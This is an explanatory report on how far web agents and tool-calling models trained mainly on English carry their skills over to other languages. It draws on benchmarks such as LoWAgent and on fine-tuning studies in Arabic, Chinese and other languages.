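# Do web agents trained mainly on English work in other languages?

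## What is a web agent, and where does language enter its work?

A web agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task in a browser. The user writes a request, such as booking a table or finding a cheap flight, and the model reads pages and issues actions (click, type, scroll) until it finishes or gives up. Developers usually start with a base model, a general model whose training usually covered many languages, and train it further on examples of browsing. For many web agents, those examples are mostly or entirely in English. People who shop in Hindi or deal with a government office in Arabic therefore have reason to wonder whether these agents will work for them. The answer depends partly on where language enters the agent's work, which includes more than the request and the page.

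### The agent's loop

Microsoft's *Fara1.5-4B*, released in May 2026, is a convenient example because the company has described its training in some detail. The model is small, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and works only in browsers. Microsoft illustrates its use with a request for a table for two at a Sunnyvale sushi place on Friday at 7pm.

Software around the model takes a screenshot of the browser and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model writes brief reasoning about what the page shows and what to do next, followed by exactly one action in a fixed format, such as a left click at certain pixel coordinates or a web search for certain words. The software carries out the action, then takes a screenshot of the new or changed page. This repeats until the model issues a "terminate" action with its final answer. The model can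 also send the user a question, and Microsoft trained it to do so at critical points, such as a payment or the entry of personal data.

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, the paper on the model's predecessor, write the record of one attempt, which they call a trajectory, roughly like this:

(q, o₀, r₀, a₀, o₁, r₁, a₁, …)

Here q is the user's request, o an observation of the browser, r the model's reasoning and a its action. At step t the model predicts the next reasoning and action from everything so far:

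P(rₜ, aₜ | q, o₀, r₀, a₀, …, oₜ)

Each of these variables can have a language. The request q has a command language, and the observation o has a page language. The reasoning r is in whatever language the model writes. An action has a language only some of the time, such as when the agent types a search term rather than clicking on a pair of coordinates.

Screenshots take a lot of computation to process, so both generations of Fara keep only the three most recent, along with all the earlier reasoning and actions as text. By the tenth step, the agent has lost the first seven screenshots and has only its own notes on them. If it took those notes in English while working on a Hindi site, it would have to go back to the page to recover anything it mistranslated or left out.

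### What the agent reads

Developers give agents the page in one of three forms, or a mix of them, and each form exposes different text.

Some web agents, such as Fara1.5-4B, work from screenshots, which show only what a person would see on the screen. The text is pixels, so the model has to recognise the script before it can interpret the words. Anything below the visible part of the page is missing until the agent scrolls.

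Page code (HTML) supplies text as characters, so the agent doesn't have to recognise the script from an image. The code also contains text that visitors never see, such as link addresses and the internal names of form fields, which programmers often write in English whatever the language of the site. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of six purpose-built websites in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. It gives the agent a reduced version of the code: the page's address and title, a numbered list of links, and a numbered list of forms with their fields, current values, options and buttons. The agent replies with a command such as "click 7". The sites show Urdu in Nastaliq, a right-to-left script, but an agent doing the text tasks never has to find a Nastaliq button on a screen. Only the visual tasks add a screenshot, with the same numbers drawn on it.

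The third form is the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers and similar software. It lists each element with a role (button, link, text field) and a name. It is usually much shorter than the code and, like the code, gives text as characters, but its quality depends on whoever built the site. In their work on Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues found that trees can be poorly maintained, missing, or full of hidden elements that distract an agent. On a translated site, someone may also have translated a button's visible label but not its name in the tree. They used trees to generate training data, then replaced each chosen element with the coordinates of its centre so that the finished model could work without trees.

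An agent may understand Amharic when it receives the text as characters but misread it in a screenshot, so a language result obtained with one form of input may not hold for another.

### From base model to web agent

An agent learns most of its languages during pretraining, when a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text and, nowadays, images. Fara1.5-4B inherits its languages from Qwen3.5-4B, a model made by Alibaba's Qwen team, which claims support for "201 languages and dialects".

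The figure of 201 supported languages is best read as the developer's claim about coverage, with measured quality for far fewer. Among the test scores for which Qwen's model card (the public description that accompanies a model) gives the number of languages, the largest number is 55, for a translation benchmark on which the 4-billion-parameter model scores 66.6 and the 9-billion-parameter model scores 72.6.

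Before Microsoft started, Qwen had also trained the model well beyond pretraining, including practice in simulated agent environments. By Qwen's own figures, the model could already complete 35.6% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, and 58.6% in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. Microsoft's English data therefore refined a skill at operating interfaces that the model already partly had. The languages covered in the earlier agent practice matter a good deal for the question of transfer, but Qwen does not specify them in its model card.

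Microsoft's own contribution was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate demonstrations. If X is everything the model has received so far and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the demonstrated response, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the demonstration in turn. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, in *Fara1.5*, Microsoft's announcement of the model family, explain that each step of a trajectory serves as one training example and that the loss applies to the tokens of the reasoning and the action. This has a consequence for language. The text of an English page is input, which the model learns to make use of. The English reasoning is output, which it learns to reproduce token by token. If fine-tuning of this kind pushes an agent towards English anywhere, one would expect to see it first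 in the reasoning.

The demonstrations are synthetic. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, attempted tasks on live websites and on six artificial ones that imitate services such as e-mail and calendars, while another model played the user and answered questions. Automatic verifiers judged whether each attempt was correct, whether it was efficient and whether it consulted the user properly. Awadallah and colleagues discarded any attempt that failed any of these tests. Trajectories from the open web make up 60% of the final mix of about 2 million samples. Artificial environments account for 12.8%, and form filling and exchanges with users for 12.5%. Most of the rest is practice in grounding (finding the place on the screen where an action applies) and in answering questions about images. Instruction following and safety together make up 0.1%.

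A verifier is itself a language model and makes mistakes. The one used for Fara-7B agreed with human judges 83.3% of the time, and Microsoft has since switched to a newer one. Even so, the training method works in English. Fara1.5-4B completes 57.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on popular live sites. The GPT-5.4 system that produced its training demonstrations completes 83.4%.

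Microsoft's model card reports approximately 1 billion text tokens of training data and lists languages other than English as out of scope because the "training data is English-only". It does not give the language of the instructions, web pages and reasoning separately. Modern pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens, so it would be surprising if the model had lost its Spanish after training on a billion more. It is less clear whether the model can still use Spanish while operating a browser.

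Reinforcement learning is the other common way to train on agent tasks. Here the model produces its own attempts, and a reward tells the training program which were better. Monjur and colleagues trained two open models in this way. For a given page they had the model propose eight actions, and they gave a reward of 1 to each action with the same effect as the one in a reference solution (opening the same page, for example) and 0 to the others. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares the eight with each other. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, who use it as well, write the advantage of attempt j as

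Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where R is the reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three of the eight actions are right. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each right action gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77, and training makes the former more likely and the latter less.

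A reward for effects depends on what happens on the page, not on the language the model reasons in, whereas supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to copy the wording of its examples. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. Training with such rewards can therefore improve a model very little in a language where the base model almost always fails.

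All this training history makes it hard to tell what English-only fine-tuning does. If a general-purpose model does badly on Hindi websites, the cause could be any part of its training. To isolate the effect of English-only fine-tuning, researchers have to fine-tune copies of the same base model on data in different languages and compare them. Such experiments are much rarer than multilingual benchmarks, which measure how well finished models perform.

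### Command language and page language

A user who wants a blue cotton shirt for less than 30 euros might give the command in English or Spanish, and the shop might be in either language, which gives four combinations.

| Command | Page | Search term that works | Price on the page | Button to find | Report to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | blue cotton shirt | €29.90 | Add to cart | in English |
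| English | Spanish | camisa azul de algodón | 29,90 € | Añadir al carrito | in Spanish shop terms, put into English |
| Spanish | English | blue cotton shirt | €29.90 | Add to cart | in English shop terms, put into Spanish |
| Spanish | Spanish | camisa azul de algodón | 29,90 € | Añadir al carrito | in Spanish |

With an English command on an English page, the agent can copy words from the request into the search box and look for the same words in the results. English-only fine-tuning trains the agent for this situation. With an English command on a Spanish page, the agent has to translate the search term into Spanish, read "29,90" as 29.90 rather than 2,990, and recognise the button by its Spanish label. With a Spanish command on an English page, the agent has to translate the search term into English, and may find nothing if it copies "camisa" into the search box.

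When the instruction and the website are both in Spanish, the agent can again copy words from one to the other. In that respect the all-Spanish task is easier than either mixed one, even though it is the furthest from the training data. Working outside English and translating between languages are separate difficulties, and a task can involve one without the other. An agent that reasons in English on an all-Spanish task has to translate anyway, from Spanish when it reads and back into Spanish whenever it types.

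Benchmarks cover different combinations of command language and page language. In *LoWAgent* the two always match, so we cannot tell from its results whether an agent had trouble with the Bengali request or the Bengali page. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025), a benchmark of desktop tasks on Apple computers, offers both the commands and the system interface in five languages, which allows 25 pairings. Its main results use matching pairs, and the paper reports that a mismatch can lower success further. *WindowsWorld* (2026), which also tests desktop agents, compares English commands with Chinese ones that have the same meaning. Agents understood and planned better from the English commands, and the difference was most noticeable for Gemini-3-Flash.

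Working across languages does not always hurt an agent's performance much, though. *J-tau* (2026) tests agents that converse with users in Japanese and call software tools instead of browsing. In one version, the tool descriptions, the values passed to the tools and the error messages all stayed in English, and sufficiently capable models lost little performance. This may be an easy case, because tool descriptions are shorter and more regular than an ordinary shop page.

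### The agent's own words

Besides the user's words and the page's, there are the words the agent produces: its reasoning and the text it types.

The language an agent reasons in can be set separately from the language of its task. Yang and colleagues ran UI-TARS, one of the open models they tested, with its reasoning in Chinese, and it completed 7.6% of the Chinese tasks and 5.3% of the English ones. With 171 tasks in each language, that is 13 successes against 9, far too few to support a conclusion about which language it handles better. But the run does show that an agent can reason in Chinese during a benchmark labeled "English".

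A model can enter text in the wrong language in two ways. Chauhan and colleagues, who study models that fill in structured requests to other software, describe a Spanish food order in which the model picks the right function but enters the dish in English, so the order fails even though the meaning is correct. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes the reverse, in which a model copies a value from the user's Chinese or Hindi into a field that accepts only English. For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the error rate was 10% with English requests, 49.5% with Chinese, 40% with Hindi and 18% with Igbo. Igbo has by far the least training text of the four languages but a lower error rate than Chinese or Hindi, so knowing a language well evidently does not stop a model from entering it in the wrong field.

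Both of these studies concern function calls rather than browsing, but a web agent does much the same thing when it types, because its action includes text that has to be in some language. The right language depends on what the text is for. In the Spanish shop, the search term should be in Spanish, the gift message should be in the language of the person who gets the shirt, and the buyer's name, the brand and the discount code should stay exactly as they are. An agent would therefore fail here if it translated everything or nothing.

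### Measuring the language gap

The language gap is the success rate in English minus the success rate in another language on equivalent tasks. One can state it in percentage points, or as a relative loss, which is the same difference divided by the English rate:

gap in points = S(English) − S(other)

relative loss = (S(English) − S(other)) / S(English)

Suppose agent A's success rate falls from 80% in English to 60% in Spanish, and agent B's falls from 20% to 10%. A loses more points (20 versus 10), but B has the larger relative loss, because it loses half of its successes and A loses a quarter. The drop in points is the number of extra tasks in a hundred that fail when the language changes. Relative loss is a closer measure of how much of an agent's skill carried over. In this report, "language gap" means the drop in points unless stated otherwise.

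A weak agent can have a small gap in points simply because its English score is low. On *LoWAgent*'s text tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeds 86.4% of the time in English and loses 3.7 points in Bengali. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, succeeds 12.7% of the time in English and loses 1.8 points. Gemma is still the worse choice for a Bengali website, and the relative losses, about 4% for Gemini and 14% for Gemma, reflect that better. It is not always obvious which measure a published figure uses. The 28.8% drop that Yang and colleagues report for Arabic is a relative loss. Average success across their agents fell from 19.3% to 13.7%, which is 5.6 points.

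## Does a skill fine-tuned in English carry over to other languages?

A skill fine-tuned in English partly carries over to other languages. In studies that varied the language of the training data, models fine-tuned only on English usually learned to choose the right action in other languages too. They were worse at supplying the text that goes with the action, and one screen-operating agent tuned on English pages was right only half as often on Chinese ones. Most of the evidence comes from tool calling, in which a model sends a structured request to other software, such as a weather service, instead of operating a web page.

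### Why a skill might transfer, and why it might not

Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement in one language from training in another. It can happen because a model uses largely the same weights for all its languages. The model turns text into lists of numbers called representations. If an English sentence and its Spanish translation produce similar representations, a change in how the model handles one will also change how it handles the other.

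This is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies its input h by a table of weights W. One step of plain gradient descent on example i changes W by −η gᵢhᵢᵀ. Here hᵢ is the layer's input for that example, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the layer's output for a new input h has shifted by

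ΔW h = −η Σ gᵢ (hᵢ · h)

The product hᵢ · h is large when the two representations point in the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. If an agent is trained on an example of clicking "Add to cart" on an English page, and the model represents "Añadir al carrito" on a Spanish page in almost the same way, the example changes the agent's behavior on both pages by nearly the same amount. If the two representations are at right angles, the example doesn't change what the agent does in Spanish. A real model has many layers that change together, with non-linear steps between them, so the formula explains why transfer happens but can't predict how much of it there will be.

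*MPR-GUI* (2025) intervened on the internal layers of models that read screens and narrowed the performance gap between English and other languages by 5.4% on average. This suggests that the models already had part of the skill but had trouble using it in the other languages.

The same overlap can do harm. A demonstration in English teaches the model what the developer intends (this button puts the shirt in the cart), but also accidental habits, such as writing its reasoning in English. Both spread to Spanish inputs. Every English example fits both the rule "write in the user's language" and the rule "write in English", so the model can't learn from English-only data which one is intended. Training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the researchers' term for losing an old ability while learning a new one. If the model gets worse at something it could previously do in Spanish, the training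 loss doesn't rise, because the data contains no Spanish examples.

### English-only instruction tuning

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, saw both transfer and a harmful pull towards English in the same experiments. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model that only continues text to follow requests. They tuned Meta's LLaMA-2, which was pretrained mostly on English, on 15,000 English instructions with answers, then gave it requests in French, Portuguese and Russian. Native or fluent speakers scored its answers to 30 requests from 0 to 2.

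The 13-billion-parameter model scored 1.77 for helpfulness in English and an average of 1.35 in the other three languages. It nearly always answered in the right language (a score of 1.87). Its main weakness was factual accuracy, where it scored 1.80 in English and 1.46 in the other languages. For example, it could explain the rules of a sport popular in the United States when asked in English, but often invented them when asked in the other languages.

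Results were much worse with 1,000 carefully chosen English examples instead of 15,000. Helpfulness was still 1.60 in English but fell to 0.94 in the other languages, and the score for answering in the right language fell to 1.27. Too high a learning rate also made the model slip into English. A developer who tested either model only in English could easily have missed the problem. Microsoft trained Fara1.5 on 2 million samples, so the failure caused by a small training set seems less likely there, though the learning rate matters too.

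These results show the model overfitting to English, which is not quite the same as forgetting. Evidence of forgetting would be a task the model could do in Russian before the training but not afterwards, and LLaMA-2 did not reliably follow instructions in any language before it was tuned.

In Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiments, the model fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) was less helpful outside English than the fully fine-tuned one (1.14 against 1.35). LoRA might be expected to protect the other languages because it changes less of the model. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two much smaller tables. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, Emanuilov (2025) used LoRA to train Bulgarian models to call tools, with trainable weights equal to only about 1% of each model's size, and reports that the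 models kept their language understanding on Bulgarian benchmarks. But the training conversations were in Bulgarian, with most of the tool descriptions in English, so this doesn't tell us whether English-only data would have been as harmless.

The 2024 LLaMA-2 result was encouraging for anyone who could afford to collect only English data. Chirkova and Nikoulina found that adding French, Portuguese and Russian translations of the training set improved the model's score for answering in the right language but did not make its answers more helpful. In later experiments on tool calling, data in other languages helped much more. One likely reason is that a chat answer can be worded in many equally helpful ways, while a single wrong value can make a tool call fail. There was already a hint of this in 2024, when LLaMA-2 followed instructions to format its answer as a web page 57% of the time in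 English and 14% of the time in Russian, although there were few such requests and it had no such trouble with a simpler format.

### Tool calls in 29 languages

In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) assembled 17,540 requests in 29 languages. A model can satisfy each request by calling one or more of 3,571 real online services. It writes a short thought, then names the service and fills in its parameters. Zhang and Zhu set aside 1,750 requests for testing and divided the data by service, so many of the services in the test were new to the models.

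They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on either the full training set or only its English part, and tested both versions on non-English requests. The table shows recall, the share of the required tools that a model selected, for three of the models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | English only | All languages | English-only gain as a share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.6% | 79.1% (+22.6) | 98.5% (+42.0) | 54% |
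| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 73.9% | 88.3% (+14.4) | 93.6% (+19.6) | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 49.5% | 77.7% (+28.2) | 89.8% (+40.3) | 70% |

The gains that Zhang and Zhu report with a percent sign are in percentage points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, subtracting each gain from its final score gives the same starting score, 73.94%. So the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model gained 42.0 points from training on all languages, 19.4 more than from training on English alone.

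The last column is a rough measure of transfer:

share = gain from English-only training / gain from training on all languages

By this measure, English data alone gave between half and three quarters of the benefit. It improved every model, including a fourth model that gained 31.9 points, so there is no sign here that English-only fine-tuning harmed tool selection in other languages.

Some of the remaining benefit may come from having more training examples rather than from language, because the English-only training set was smaller. English accounts for 12,187 of the 17,540 requests, so if the training set had the same proportions, the English-only models saw about 11,000 examples and the others 15,790.

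The two sets also covered different services. Zhang and Zhu had GPT-4o write each request in the language of the country where the service operates, and in English if the service was global. A model trained only on the English part therefore missed most of the practice with Chinese services as well as with the Chinese language. A fairer test would keep the number of examples and the services the same and change only the language.

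The results also provide little evidence about most of the 29 languages. About two thirds of the non-English requests are in Chinese (3,504 of 5,353), while Arabic has 89, Swahili 29 and Zulu 2. Qwen's models come from a Chinese company, so it is risky to assume that Swahili benefits from English training as much as Chinese does.

The experiment does provide useful evidence on the language of the model's reasoning, where a pull towards English should show up first. Zhang and Zhu measured how often the model's thought was in the same language as the request. For the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model, the figure was 80.4% before fine-tuning, 83.6% after English-only training and 91.6% after training on all languages. English-only training did not push the model's reasoning into English. The English examples could have taught the model either to think in English or to think in the user's language,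 and it seems to have learned the second, which is more useful. Zhang and Zhu used LoRA with a learning rate that Chirkova and Nikoulina had found suitable for it, so more aggressive training might have produced a different result.

### The same examples in English and Arabic

Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, came much closer to the fairer test. They took two English tool-calling datasets, with about 155,000 training examples in total, and used a Gemini model to translate the users' requests and the values passed to the tools into Arabic. The tool and parameter names stayed in English. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on a mix of the English data and another on a mix of the Arabic data, with the same settings.

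The base model was Fanar, a 9-billion-parameter model from Qatar. According to *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the first generation's pretraining data was 40% Arabic and 50% English. Transfer to Arabic should therefore be easier than transfer to a language the model had barely seen.

Both copies named the right tool 97% to 99% of the time on held-out examples from the same two datasets, whether the request was in English or Arabic. So the ability to choose the right tool transferred almost completely in both directions for familiar kinds of tool.

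The researchers also tested the models on tools that were not in the training data. One set had eight tools, for jobs such as translation, image generation and adding vowel marks to Arabic text. The other had a single tool that answers questions about Islam. A call counts as fully correct only if the tool and all the values passed to it are right. Dividing that figure by the share of requests for which the model named the right tool shows how often it filled in the values correctly once it had chosen well:

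values right, given the right tool = fully correct calls / right tool named

| Tools and language of request | Training data | Right tool named | Fully correct | Values right, given the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tools, Arabic | English | 66% | 45% | 68% |
| Eight tools, Arabic | Arabic | 82% | 77% | 94% |
| Eight tools, English | English | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| Eight tools, English | Arabic | 80% | 56% | 70% |
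| Islamic questions, Arabic | English | 25% | 14% | 56% |
| Islamic questions, Arabic | Arabic | 47% | 36% | 77% |
| Islamic questions, English | English | 44% | 33% | 75% |
| Islamic questions, English | Arabic | 58% | 33% | 57% |

The Arabic-trained model named the right tool more often in both languages. With the eight tools, it led by 16 points on Arabic requests and 10 points on English ones. On the Islamic questions, it led by 22 and 14 points. So most of its advantage had little to do with training and testing in the same language. The remaining 6 to 8 points are weak evidence that matching the languages helps, because each test had 1,000 requests and each condition had one training run.

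Part of the explanation is that the Arabic-trained model was more likely to call tools in general. When none of the eight tools applied, it correctly called none 90% of the time in Arabic and 92% in English, compared with 97% and 98% for the English-trained model. Ersoy and colleagues suggest instead that the Arabic data covered the subjects of the special tools better, but this is doubtful because the Arabic data were translated from the English.

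Language had a much clearer effect on the values passed to the tools. In all four comparisons in the last column, the model did better by 10 to 26 points when its training language matched the language of the request. For English requests, this advantage doesn't appear in the scores for fully correct calls, because the Arabic-trained model named the right tool more often but filled in the values less well.

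The researchers examined 249 cases from all their experiments in which a model had chosen the right tool but filled in its values incorrectly. Among the Arabic cases, 53.1% had a value in the wrong language. The model had typically understood the request but passed on an English translation of what the user had written. Chauhan and colleagues describe the same failure in the Spanish food order, and here English-only training made it more common.

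Not all of these errors would matter to a user. An image generator may well accept an English description in place of an Arabic one, but a tool that adds vowel marks to Arabic text is useless if it receives an English translation. Half of all the errors in the sample were paraphrases, such as "What is Islam?" in place of a longer question with the same meaning. Many of those calls would presumably have worked. The figures for fully correct calls are therefore stricter than a test of whether the tool produced a useful result.

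After the researchers added training examples of these nine tools in English and Arabic, at least 99% of the calls were fully correct in each language.

In the Arabic study, the choice of tool transferred almost perfectly on familiar tools, but the English-trained Fanar was 16 and 22 points behind on Arabic requests for unfamiliar ones. That is not very different from Zhang and Zhu's result, where English-only training left the models 5 to 19 points behind on a test that included many services new to them. Training on Arabic also helped with English requests, so some of the benefit of Zhang and Zhu's multilingual data may likewise have had nothing to do with the language of the test. We can't check, because their ablation covers only non-English requests.

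The two studies agree less about whether skill at filling in parameter values carries over. In Zhang and Zhu's test, English-only training gave the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model 87% of the full gain in filling in calls, compared with 70% for choosing tools. But their score gives partial credit for each correct parameter, while the Arabic study requires every value in the call to be right.

*Fanar 2.0*, the technical report on a new generation of Fanar, presents the same five experiments on the same 9-billion-parameter models, with identical figures. The new generation's main language model has 27 billion parameters, but the report doesn't repeat the comparison between English and Arabic training on that model. The two publications therefore count as one piece of evidence, and we don't know whether a larger model would make fewer of these mistakes.

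### Knowing when not to call a tool

A model also has to recognise when no available tool fits the request. The nearest equivalent in browsing is deciding not to act, which an agent may need to do when a click would have consequences the user didn't ask for.

Ersoy and colleagues tested this with another version of Fanar, which had already had general instruction tuning in Arabic and English. After English-only tool training, it correctly refrained from calling any of the eight tools for 87% of the English requests that needed none, but only 74% of the Arabic ones. With tool training in both languages, these figures rose to 94% in English and 89% in Arabic. The share of requests for which it correctly called a tool barely changed, staying at 86% in Arabic and rising from 80% to 81% in English. With the Islamic question service, however, the model trained on both languages refrained from calling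 the tool more often in Arabic, but also missed more of the requests that needed it.

The base model, with English-only tool training and no general instruction tuning, correctly refrained from calling tools 97% of the time in Arabic, which suggests that restraint can transfer from English. The excess calls appeared only when general instruction tuning came first, and Ersoy and colleagues think this tuning gave the model a bias towards calling tools. The English tool data limited these calls better in English than in Arabic, and adding Arabic data recovered much of the difference. The researchers don't say whether the bilingual training set was the same size as the English one, so some of the improvement might have come from having more data.

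### From tool calls to web pages

Tool calling leaves out much of what makes a web agent's job hard. The model receives a list of tools, and in the Arabic study their descriptions could stay in English while the user wrote in Arabic. A web agent has to work out what it can do from the page itself, which on an Arabic site is in Arabic. Most of the requests in Zhang and Zhu's collection need a single tool, and Ersoy and colleagues tested each turn of longer conversations separately. A purchase on a website may take dozens of steps, each depending on the ones before.

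Browsing may give an agent more chance to correct a language mistake than the tool-calling tests do, since those tests count the first wrong value as a failure. An agent that types "blue cotton shirt" into a Spanish shop's search box and gets no results can try again in Spanish.

*SpiritSight Agent* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. The researchers tuned SpiritSight, an agent that works from screenshots, on either English data alone or the same English data plus Chinese data. They measured step success, the share of steps at which the agent takes the correct action.

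| Fine-tuning data | Step success on English pages | Step success on Chinese pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.6% | 24.5% |
| English and Chinese | 49.2% | 49.3% |

After English-only tuning, the language gap was 24.1 points. Adding Chinese data closed it completely, at no cost in English.

As in Zhang and Zhu's experiment, the training sets differed in size. But if the agent had only needed more examples of any kind, the additional data should also have helped on English pages, where results improved by only 0.6 points. The benefit came from something specific to the Chinese data. This could be the language or the sites, since Chinese websites may arrange their pages differently from English ones. Separating the two would require translated versions of the same sites.

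The gap is striking because, before the final tuning, Huang and colleagues had trained SpiritSight on 755,000 screenshots of web pages in a variety of languages, mostly to find and read the text and icons on them. Its practice with multi-step tasks in that earlier stage came from Android phones. Being able to read pages in other languages was evidently not enough for it to carry out tasks on them as reliably as on English pages.

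It isn't clear whether the English-only tuning made the agent worse on Chinese pages. The 24.5% could reflect forgetting, if the agent scored higher before the final tuning, or weak transfer, if it improved less than it did in English. Telling these apart would require the agent's score on Chinese pages before that tuning.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The kind of reinforcement learning Monjur and colleagues used for *LoWAgent* might bias a model less towards English, since it doesn't reward copied wording.

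When an agent's success rate on single steps halves, its rate of completed tasks can also fall by much more than half. If a task takes three steps, each step succeeds independently, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, then an agent that gets 49.3% of steps right finishes about 12% of such tasks, and one that gets 24.5% right finishes about 1.5%. These figures exaggerate how often an agent would fail on a live site, because real agents can sometimes correct themselves and a test of single steps may mark a workable alternative as wrong. But unless the agent recovers from most of its mistakes, the relative loss will be larger for completed tasks than for single steps, and it will grow with the length of the task.

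## How do agents perform on websites and interfaces in other languages?

Agents usually do worse on websites and interfaces in other languages than on English ones, but the size of the drop varies widely. On one set of matched websites, the most successful model succeeded on about 2% fewer tasks in Hindi than in English, while a small open model succeeded on over 80% fewer in Amharic than in English.

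For most of these results, researchers prompted general-purpose models to act as agents by listing the available actions and asking for one at a time. These results therefore measure the language gap, but not how much of it comes from English-only fine-tuning.

### Six websites in five languages

Monjur and colleagues made the cleanest comparison on websites in *LoWAgent*. Its six sites are a shop, a discussion forum, a used-car marketplace, a railway booking service, a government portal and an airline. Each exists in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, with the same code and records, so a request to buy a certain product has the same correct outcome in every language. The researchers used an AI model to help translate the sites, and native speakers checked the translations. On most of the sites, the researchers also changed the numerals and converted the prices, then recalculated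 any answer that depended on a price.

Each of the 600 tasks appears in all five languages, making 3,000 task instances. Some require finding information, and some require making a change, such as placing an order. Others are impossible, and the agent must recognise this and answer "N/A". The agent gets 30 or 40 actions per task and succeeds only if it passes every check.

The table gives success rates on the 450 text tasks in each language, with relative losses calculated from them.

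| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic | Relative loss, Hindi | Relative loss, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% | 16% | 52% |
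| Gemma3-27B | 52.9% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.1% | 36.4% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 19% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% | 28% | 84% |
| Gemma3-4B | 12.7% | 12.7% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 0% | 53% |

The average gap across the eight models is 7.5 points in Hindi, 9.7 in Bengali, 10.5 in Urdu and about 18 in Amharic. The smallest differences may be due to chance. Gemini's loss in Hindi is about 7 tasks out of 450, compared with about 33 in Amharic.

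None of the eight models is its developer's strongest, and the researchers ran each at its lowest reasoning setting. At that setting, Gemini and the two GPT Luna models did not reason before acting. The absolute scores are therefore probably lower than these models could reach with more reasoning.

Results also vary widely between sites, which the averages don't show. GPT-6 Luna completed 90.7% of the shop's tasks in English but 44.0% in Urdu. On the forum, it completed 86.7% in both languages. Without the shop, its overall gap between English and Urdu would shrink from 15.6 points to 9.3. Gemini's completion rate on the same shop was only slightly lower in Urdu (92.0%) than in English (93.3%).

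It isn't clear what made the shop so hard for GPT-6 Luna. Monjur and colleagues show one shopping attempt in Bengali in which an agent found the right sort of product but skipped the price filter, then chose an item over the user's price limit. Local currency can't be the whole explanation, because the car and railway sites convert their prices too, and GPT-6 Luna lost only 5 and 8 points on them in Urdu. With 75 tasks per site in each language, some of the variation is noise, but a drop of nearly 47 points is far too large to be explained that way. Someone who wanted an agent for shopping in Urdu would learn little from its average over all six sites.

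The remaining 150 tasks require the agent to recognise something in a picture, such as a product in a photograph. All the models did worse on these. Gemini, the best of the models, completed about 60% of them in English. Success rates were again lower in the other four languages, and they fell more for the open models than for the closed ones.

### Cookie notices and pop-ups

To imitate the interruptions on real websites, the researchers repeated the text tasks with a cookie notice and an advertisement for an app, both translated into each language. The cookie notice appears first, and the agent has to click its close link. The next page it loads shows the advertisement, with "Install the app" listed above "No thanks". Clicking "Install the app" takes the agent away from the site and fails the task.

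These are the averages over the six sites for seven of the models.

| Model | English, no interruptions | English, with interruptions | Amharic, no interruptions | Amharic, with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 11.3% | 79.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 43.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 32.9% | 30.9% | 10.4% |
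| Gemma3-27B | 52.9% | 14.2% | 34.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.1% | 14.9% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 33.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

Gemini went from best to one of the worst when interruptions were added. Monjur and colleagues say its success rate fell from near 80% to below 20% across languages, which is roughly right, although its Bengali average is 20.9%. Interruptions lowered its success rate in English by 75 points, about ten times the drop from English to Amharic without them.

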